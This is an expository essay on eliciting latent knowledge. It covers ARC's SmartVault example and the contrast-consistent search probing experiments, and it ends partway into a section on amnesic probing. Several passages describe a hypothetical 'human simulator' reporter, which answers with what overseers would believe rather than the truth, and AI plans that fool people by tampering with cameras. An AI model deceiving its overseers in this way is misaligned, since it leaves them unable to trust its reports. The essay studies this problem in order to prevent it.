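To find out, they need some account of what happens inside the predictor, and they choose a simple one. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. For every node it gives the probability of each value, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it (its "parents"). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

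$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i} P\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{parents}(x_i)\big).$$

In a small net for the vault, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "someone has tampered with the camera" might both have arrows to "the camera shows a diamond". Inference means fixing the observed nodes and calculating the probabilities of the others. For instance, if the camera shows an empty pedestal, theft becomes much more likely. Generating a random scene from a Bayes net is easy, since one can start at the top and follow the arrows, but inference can be very hard because it requires finding the best explanation of what one has seen.

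In the test case, the predictor does inference in a large Bayes net. Its nodes may range from high-level facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to low-level ones, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, computes a joint distribution over the other nodes, and uses it to predict the later footage. When it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, some part of that distribution must represent the tampering.

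The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They take the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage as given, infer the values of the other nodes in their net, and answer each question from the relevant nodes.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues hope to get a reporter they call the direct translator. It takes the distribution that the predictor has already computed, works out the value of each node in the human net as a function of the predictor's nodes, and answers the question from those values. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for each position in space, whose value is whatever is there. The direct translator goes through the positions until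 it finds the diamond, then picks the value in the human net that covers that position.

The predictor doesn't need to share our concepts. If an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, nothing in its model may correspond to a single lasting chair. It should still say yes when asked whether this is the chair you were sitting on a minute ago. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, calling it the same chair would be plainly wrong.

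When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues think mismatches between theories of physics are convenient examples but unlikely in practice. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal workings don't look like any abstraction a person would recognise. They admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should be, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both make good predictions because they correspond to the same reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human net.

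The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It reads only three things from the predictor: the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage. It then infers what a person who saw these would conclude, and answers accordingly. If $T$ is the translation from the predictor's nodes to the human ones, $I_H$ is human inference, and $\mathrm{ans}_Q$ looks up the answer to $Q$ in the human net, the two reporters compute

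$$r_{\text{direct}}(Q,z) = \mathrm{ans}_Q\big(T(z)\big), \qquad r_{\text{sim}}(Q,z) = \mathrm{ans}_Q\big(I_H(v,\,a,\,\hat v')\big).$$

The direct translator fills in the human net with what the person should believe, given what the predictor has worked out. The human simulator fills it in with what the person would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" might look like this:

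| What happens | What the camera shows | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a clumsily placed photograph | The edges of a photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it after flawless tampering | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

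In the first three rows, the person and the predictor both correctly work out what happened. The truth, the person's belief and the label are therefore the same, so both reporters have a loss of exactly 0, and more examples of this kind would not separate them. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent (the usual method of training networks, by small adjustments that reduce the loss) would find. They have shown that the human simulator can score perfectly in training and still be dishonest in the last row. That is enough to rule out a guarantee of honesty, though they have not shown that gradient descent would find the human simulator.

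A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a person thinks that a theft happens on one night in a hundred, and that one theft in a hundred comes with footage faked so well that nothing looks wrong. The person sees an undisturbed diamond and a list of actions they don't understand. For them, the chance of a theft is now $0.0001 / (0.99 + 0.0001)$, or about 1 in 10,000. The predictor, which models what the actions do to the camera, may give theft a probability of 99% while forecasting the same footage. The direct translator reports 99% and the human simulator reports 0.01%.

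Adding this case to the training set would make matters worse if people labelled it from the footage. They would mark "the diamond is safe" as correct, so the human simulator would keep its perfect score and the direct translator would lose points for its correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, because people generated them by drawing inferences from videos. In most of their report, they set labelling errors aside and ask how to get the direct translator even when people make none.

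A human simulator would also leave the SmartVault's owner no safer. Its answers match what the evaluators would have concluded on their own, so it warns them only about tampering they would have noticed anyway. The search would again favour plans that fool people.

The vault story is imprecise, and one might suspect that the problem depends on this. Christiano and colleagues therefore also work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor assigns probabilities $P(\tau)$ to complete histories $\tau$ of the grid, after ruling out those that conflict with its observations. The people in this world never see individual cells. They see how many cells are alive in each large block, and they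 explain the changing counts by means of objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. Asked how likely it is that object $o$ is at place $l$ at time $t$, the direct translator computes

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,c(o) \text{ is at } l \text{ at time } t \text{ in } \tau\,\big],$$

where $c(o)$ is the pattern of cells that makes up the object and the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The human simulator computes

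$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \sum_{\sigma} P_H\big(\sigma \mid \mathrm{obs}(\tau)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,o \text{ is at } l \text{ at time } t \text{ in } \sigma\,\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is a history told in terms of objects and $P_H$ is the probability that a person would give it after seeing the counts $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$. The counts are all that the second formula takes from each history. If some other arrangement of cells happened to produce the same counts as a D, the human simulator would report a D and the direct translator would not.

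### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues present this argument as one round of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, in this case the baseline. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details to try to find a contradiction in the scenario or show that training would produce the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must find a new test case. Otherwise the strategy has failed, and the builder must propose another.

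*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a commentary on the method, points out that a single counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, however improbable it is. In practice, Christiano and colleagues set aside some counterexamples, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularizers (training penalties that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well) to eliminate it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows one coherent rule everywhere. It also fits a general recipe for the breaker in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which is to look for a model that does exactly what the loss rewards. If people's judgments determine the loss, a model that predicts those judgments minimises it.

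Neither player has to be fully precise. Christiano and colleagues compare a loosely stated counterexample to an informal proof, which a mathematician expects someone could formalise if necessary. If they try to make a counterexample precise and fail, they take this as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. The game has the role that proof has in theoretical fields and experiment has in empirical ones, and it lets a researcher go through many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. But it also depends on the players' imagination, because a strategy is tested only against the cases they think of.

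The game could end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready to test in practice, or with a test case that defeats every strategy and undermines the intuition that a solution should exist. Christiano wants the first outcome. He writes in *My research methodology* that most techniques for preventing AI from strategically deceiving people depend on detailed facts about what networks learn and how they generalise, but he feels it should be possible to succeed however those facts turn out. In the 2021 report he put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

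Christiano and colleagues then try several more strategies, first with richer training data and then with penalties meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator. They find a counterexample to each strategy, though they consider some counterexamples much weaker than others. They then invited proposals from outsiders. A proposal earned $5,000 if the breaker needed a new kind of test case to defeat it, and up to $50,000 if it was especially promising. It had to handle every difficulty found so far, including tampering that no later action would ever reveal, such as a convincing simulation that completely cut off the camera and actuators from the world. In the contest's first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

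### Are Bayes nets too simple?

Large networks probably don't work by inference in a single Bayes net. They may use rough heuristics, different models for different situations, deductive reasoning, or methods nobody has thought of. A critic could say that a strategy's failure on an artificial Bayes-net predictor shows nothing about the networks people actually train.

Christiano and colleagues agree with the description but reject the conclusion. Their worst-case standard covers any possible predictor. They also think a realistic network probably does something similar to Bayesian inference for some parts of the world, some of the time, so a real solution would have to deal with this difficulty among others. They would find it odd if a reporter that worked on messy networks failed on this tidy one, where the honest answer is fairly clear. The counterexample also doesn't depend on Bayes nets.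 They found similar counterexamples in all the other simple test cases they tried, such as a predictor that makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

They concede that messiness may change how large a network must be before a method starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might work on real networks of up to a trillion, since most of a real network's parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world. This is a big concession for somebody who has to deploy a particular network next year. The reply as a whole counters any claim that the baseline is safe for all predictors. It does not estimate how often the baseline would fail in networks of a given size, and the builder–breaker method cannot produce such an estimate.

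### The formal goal

Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any model trained by gradient descent, including ones that have nothing to do with video. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would have trained if they had given no thought to honesty. This consists of an architecture $M_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and a training procedure that finds good weights $\theta^*$. A solution must supply a modified architecture $M^+_\theta$, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question in natural language once it has produced its other outputs. It must also supply a way to train this architecture with a similar amount of computation. The trained model $M^+$ has to satisfy

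$$\mathrm{time}(M^+) \approx \mathrm{time}(M_{\theta^*}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(M^+) \approx \mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*}),$$

where the loss is the one it receives when nobody asks it a question. Above all, when somebody does ask a question, it must never give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer $A'$.

Without the condition on the loss, a network that has learned nothing would be a trivial solution, because it can never give an answer that it knows to be worse. Christiano and colleagues limit computation to remove the economic incentive to deploy the benchmark instead of the honest version. If the honest version needed ten times as much computation, some developers would deploy the benchmark despite the risk.

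Christiano and colleagues also limit what the model has to disclose. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. The reporter may attribute this to chance, since a person has no better explanation of such a choice. Suppose instead that she asks him for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and is producing his answers. It would be unambiguously wrong to report that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school. The reporter does not have to explain the machine, but it must not give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

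### Reporters and probes as objects

A reporter and a probe can occupy the same place in a network. Both take activations as input and learn from human-labelled examples. They differ in the range of their outputs, in whether the original network stays fixed, and in how large they may need to be.

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe can only choose among 45 tags. A reporter receives a question along with the activations and must answer any straightforward question a person might ask about the scene. Christiano and colleagues also consider separate reporters for separate questions, including one that answers only a single fixed question. Such a reporter has the form of a probe, but it could still learn to be a human simulator, because someone who watches the footage has a belief about that question too.

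A probed network stays frozen, whereas ARC's goal allows a developer to fine-tune a finished predictor or to train the predictor and reporter together from the start. Joint training makes it easier for the reporter to reuse what the predictor has learned about human behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is then almost inevitable. They still concentrate on a reporter that models people without such help. This counterexample needs fewer assumptions, and techniques that only block reuse would not prevent it. Freezing the predictor doesn't prevent it either, because a human simulator needs only the two pieces of footage and the actions from the predictor.

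The two projects differ most on how large the probe can be. Hewitt and Manning restricted theirs to a single matrix to test a strict hypothesis about how BERT stores trees, and a failure would have shown that BERT doesn't store them in that form. ARC can't fix the form in advance because it wants the answer whatever form the predictor's knowledge takes. The direct translator has to be as complex as the relation between the predictor's concepts and ours, and in the worst case that relation is more complex than the predictor itself.

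Christiano and colleagues discuss the easy end of this range when they compare their problem with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's computations by examining its parts. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room, a researcher could find it by inspection, or could train a reporter with a penalty that favoured simple solutions. The researcher would still have to check that the neuron didn't represent "a human thinks there is a diamond", but looking at its connections to other neurons might be enough to check this. When a human concept is instead a very complicated function of the whole internal state, many different interpretations of the network can look right to the people checking them, and a reporter complex enough to find the concept is also complex enough to construct it from scratch.

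## The empirical position: look for truth in the models we have

Researchers can study existing networks to learn how simply they represent truth. If truth is easy to find in them, an honest reporter may be easy to train, whatever happens in ARC's worst case. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope in their report, though they want a method that doesn't depend on it. A year later, Burns and colleagues developed a method that relies on it. Like ARC, they want to find out what a model knows when people can't evaluate its answers. But they see ARC's version as a theoretical problem about the worst case, and their own as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. They use a linear probe, as a linguist might, and judge it by its average accuracy.

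Unlike the linguists, Burns and his colleagues train the probe without labels, so it can't learn people's mistakes from them. The method works the same way whether or not people can answer the question. Burns therefore thinks that success on easy questions is better evidence about hard ones than it would be for a method that relies on human feedback. He assumes that the model isn't actively trying to obscure its representations.

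### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to behave like this, and searched the activations for a direction that does.

The method turns each yes-no question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records the model's activations at the end of each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$. One text is true and the other false, but the method does not use labels showing which is which.

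There is an obvious false solution. One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe could give probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to the rest. It would be perfectly consistent and useless. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same with the "No" activations:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

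Suppose that along some direction the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average −10. The "Yes" and "No" texts about cats are at 11 and −11, and those for "Are sharks mammals?" are at 9 and −9. Subtracting each group's mean leaves 1 and −1 for cats but −1 and 1 for sharks. In this invented case, the sign is now positive for the true texts and negative for the false ones, regardless of the last word.

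The probe then computes $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}} \Big).$$

The consistency term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is 0 when at least one of them is 0. Neither is enough alone, since a probe could satisfy the first by always giving 0.5 and the second by always giving 0. To answer a question, the researcher averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and treats an average above 0.5 as "Yes".

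If the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No", the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Other outputs for the same pair compare as follows.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Undecided |
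| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to find out without labels, but in their evaluations they took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses one bit of information from the labels.

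### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, obtained by asking the model directly, without examples, and taking whichever answer it gives the higher probability. They also calibrated these answers so that half went each way. One model had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it. Over the other five models, zero-shot answers were right 62.8% of the time, calibrated zero-shot answers 67.2%, and CCS 71.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the wording of the prompt changed, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of the calibrated answers.

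An advantage of four points is hard to interpret. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about such gaps, gives the example of a model whose answers are 70% accurate while a probe of its internal state reaches 75%. This gap could arise if the probe were right and the output wrong on 15% of all questions, and the reverse were true on another 10%. Most of the disagreement would then come from two imperfect methods making different mistakes, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge about 5% of the questions.

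An experiment with misleading prompts tests for hidden knowledge more directly. Burns and colleagues gave models a prefix of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping they would continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, although Burns and colleagues saw similar behavior when the prefix answers were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

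A CCS probe trained on one task also often worked on others. Training only on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. CCS therefore finds something that sentiment, topic and common-sense questions share. This could be the truth of the text or whether people would call the text true. The scores can't distinguish these because people labelled all ten datasets, and the questions are ones people can answer.

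### Why there might be only a few candidates

Burns suspects that current language models may represent only something like what a person would say is true. He expects a much more capable model to also represent its own view of what is true, and argues that we could then find out which is which.

Burns starts from what helps a model predict text. After several true statements, more true statements are likely to follow, so it is useful to track truth, just as it helps to track whether a review is favourable. The same should hold for questions beyond human ability. If a prompt contains correct answers to several of them and the model has the knowledge to answer the next, a good predictor should continue with the right answer, which requires some internal representation of what is right. It would also be useful to represent what people in general would say, but a model would rarely need to represent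 whether Bill Gates in particular would agree, unless the text mentioned him. Burns concludes that a model would consistently represent only a small number of features that behave logically like truth.

A researcher could then list them by running CCS, searching for another consistent direction uncorrelated with the first, and repeating until none were left. Picking one candidate from $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits of information. Burns imagines needing one to three bits, or two to eight candidates. He says that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different, and that narrowing the candidates this far might solve almost the full problem.

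Suppose two candidate features are left, one for what the model believes and one for what people would say. Burns would compare them on questions that the model can answer and people can't. The feature for human opinion should stay near 0.5, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1.

The SmartVault seems to be a counterexample. A person who watches flawlessly faked footage confidently believes that the diamond is safe, rather than giving it a 50% chance. Burns answers that researchers choose the test questions and can keep to ones on which people clearly have no opinion. Once they have identified the right direction on those questions, they can use it on the footage. A limited set of questions may be enough, because the test only has to choose between two directions that the researchers already have. But each direction must mean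 the same thing on the faked footage as on the test questions. The model must also connect its latent knowledge to the sentence it is processing, and Burns is seriously worried that it might not. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program, has superhuman concepts that are not connected to language at all.

### Random probes and redundant probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) repeated the experiments on UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, which strengthens the case for CCS.

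Roger then tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because of the scoring rule, which reverses the answers of a probe that gets 30% right and scores it as 70%, so no probe can score below 50%. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of with random guessing. Burns agreed, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by 80%. He also saw the random probes' high scores as a further sign that truth is prominent in these models, though he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

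In his next experiment, Roger ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With UnifiedQA and all the datasets combined, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first direction was removed and declined only slightly over the remaining rounds. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Roger estimated that singling out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, which corresponds to about a million candidates instead of Burns's two to eight.

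Burns replied that these probes might all give the same answers. Suppose that every true text has the activations $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false text has $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. A probe that reads any one of these numbers classifies every text correctly, so with 20 numbers there are 20 perpendicular probes that agree on every text. Roger also found that the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% after he removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts. Burns took this as a hint that there is just one truth-like feature.

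He is right that perpendicular probes need not be rivals, so Roger's count doesn't refute the argument from few features. But it doesn't support the argument either, because on these datasets a probe for truth and a probe for accepted opinion would agree almost everywhere and so look like a single feature. Counting the candidates that matter would require questions on which they give different answers.

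Roger also measured the CCS loss on new questions, which Burns and colleagues had not reported. It was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4. The probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, but scored the correct one higher, so the averaging step still produced a correct answer. Burns said that he cared more about accuracy, and that the difficult questions could be included in the training data, since they need no labels. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way to get answers, but a weaker defence of the original rationale, because a probe that breaks the rule for negation on new questions and still answers them correctly can't owe that accuracy to obeying the rule.

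### Arbitrary features and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked this rationale with a short proof. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Its loss on each question is

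$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. So the probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question according to the number of letters.

They also proved that one can start from any probe and change its answers to any others without changing its loss. On each question whose answer should change, one replaces $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ with $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. (This theorem uses a symmetrical version of the loss, which corrects a bias in the original towards low probabilities.)

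Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems only show that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the number of letters, and even if one can, training may not find the weights. But linearity does not always rule out arbitrary answers. If a network stored each of $d$ facts in its own dimension, as $+1$ when a text asserted the fact and $-1$ when a text denied it, a linear probe could choose the sign of each dimension freely, so $2^d$ directions would respect negation perfectly. Real networks probably don't store facts this way, so how many truth-like directions they contain and which one CCS finds remain empirical questions.

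Farquhar and colleagues inserted distractions into the text. They used three of the original datasets and three models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

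One experiment randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy at judging the reviews. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions behaved similarly, but the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

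This looks like a small-scale version of ARC's human simulator, because the output of a probe trained without any labels tracks what somebody thinks. Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation, which is that the probe may only detect whether the final word matches the word after "Alice thinks it is", since that match also reverses when "positive" changes to "negative". That would still be a failure, but it wouldn't involve beliefs.

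Their next experiment is harder to explain away, because Alice doesn't give an opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, when she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while doing well on all the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so CCS can settle on either the correct topic or Alice's answer when both are present, depending on those weights. PCA and k-means mostly stayed with the correct topic, so this result is narrower than the one with the explicit opinion.

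Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS agrees with PCA, which does not use the consistency rule, much more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would agree. In the original experiments, a version of PCA had reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. The accuracy of CCS therefore seems to come mostly from comparing paired texts, which cancels out nearly everything except the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If another difference between the texts is more prominent, the probe will find that one instead.

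They answer Burns's argument. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and all of these beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as truth. Adding more rules wouldn't help much, because the beliefs of a coherent simulated person would satisfy them too. The experiments don't show that models represent many such beliefs all the time, because Alice appears in the prompts and Burns had allowed for features that appear only when the text mentions a person. But people who ask a model questions often mention what they or others think, and in the SmartVault the opinion of the person watching is always relevant.

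Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues do not consider this a solution, because someone would still have to supply the labels for a model that knows more than we do. Another possibility, raised in a talk on the paper (also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*), is to examine the network's mechanisms to see whether it represents its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it simulates.

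### Where the approach stands now

The original models and results are dated, but the research continues. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to try to stop CCS from finding a distracting feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (late 2025) reworked the method mathematically, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (late 2025) added measures of how robust its answers are. Other researchers went back to using labels, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well and may be promising for eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers have also built models in which the truth differs from a character's belief, which allow a more direct test.

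The broadest recent test is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger (2026). They compared CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on labelled easy questions, mostly on Llama 3.1 models. One task was to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. When they added to the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues think agreement is the most prominent of these features to the model, so methods are most likely to pick it up instead of truth.

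They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Political leaning was already a feature of the statements, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had planted Alice's opinion.

A different problem arises when almost all the available examples belong to one class. Canavan and colleagues trained methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they could pick out malicious ones. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only one method exceeded 0.75, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on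 the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. The higher score supports the hope that truth generalises easily, because the probe was trained on simple statements unrelated to computer commands, but the drop on the smaller model shows that this generalisation is not yet reliable.

Combining several probes, or mixing CCS with labelled easy questions, helped with some distractions but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues found no method that did well on all their challenges. They worry most about failures that nobody notices. People would use these methods where they have no labels, so a probe that had picked up the wrong feature could keep giving plausible answers until something went badly wrong. ARC doubts that success in practice is enough for a similar reason, but these researchers do experiments, and they respond by building harder tests.

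*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has the same aim but doesn't use a probe. It cites CCS as evidence that a model often has knowledge before it reliably expresses it. The method trains the model itself under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. In deployment, the prompt specifies an ideal evaluator, which nobody could actually provide, in the hope that the model will extrapolate from the evaluators used in training.

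## What it means to say that the model has the information

A linguist who extracts parse trees from BERT and a vault owner worried about a rigged camera might both say that a model "has" the information they want, but they mean different things. The linguist has shown that BERT encodes the information, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. This doesn't show that BERT uses the information, meaning that its output depends on it. Christiano and colleagues need the predictor to know about the rigging, so that denying it would be a bad answer given what the predictor knows. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of encoding, although researchers who look for truth in existing models often talk about latent knowledge.

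A network's activations can encode a fact that the network has not computed. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor copies the planned actions into its activations. If the actions determine whether the camera gets rigged, a large enough probe, trained on enough correctly labelled break-ins, could predict the rigging from that copy. It would succeed even if the predictor never computed the actions' effects, because the probe would have learned to compute them itself.

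### Encoded

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not require. The task was natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Other researchers had been using probes to identify which properties a model relies on for such tasks.

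Ravichander and colleagues started from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs of sentences, and kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. If every sentence is in the past tense, tense can't help a network tell an implication from a contradiction. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs from the full collection, where tense varies. They froze the networks and trained a probe with one hidden layer to identify the tense of other sentences. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

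These are the probe's accuracies on a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across four network designs and three properties, the two networks' probe scores differed by at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the score was higher for the network that did not need the property. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the words that revealed the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training sentences.

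Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the averaging network's tense score fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. So a probe on a network trained for one task may mostly be measuring information from earlier training. The score was still above chance, though. With random vectors, it again made little difference whether tense had varied in the training data (63.75%) or not (63.07%).

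The past-tense collection was probably not pure, since the automatic rule for finding tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this weakness. The network received two strings of letters and had to determine whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* later in the string in a random half of the cases. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity encodes information the task doesn't require.

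None of this undermines the claim that a representation encodes tense. Ravichander and colleagues still recommend using probes to find out what information is available to whatever system uses the representation next. They deny that a high score shows that the model relies on the property, and they think a low score can be more informative than a high one.

### Used

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words.

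They began by training a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors. They then deleted whatever the classifier was reading. For a classifier that reads a single direction $w$, this means replacing each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

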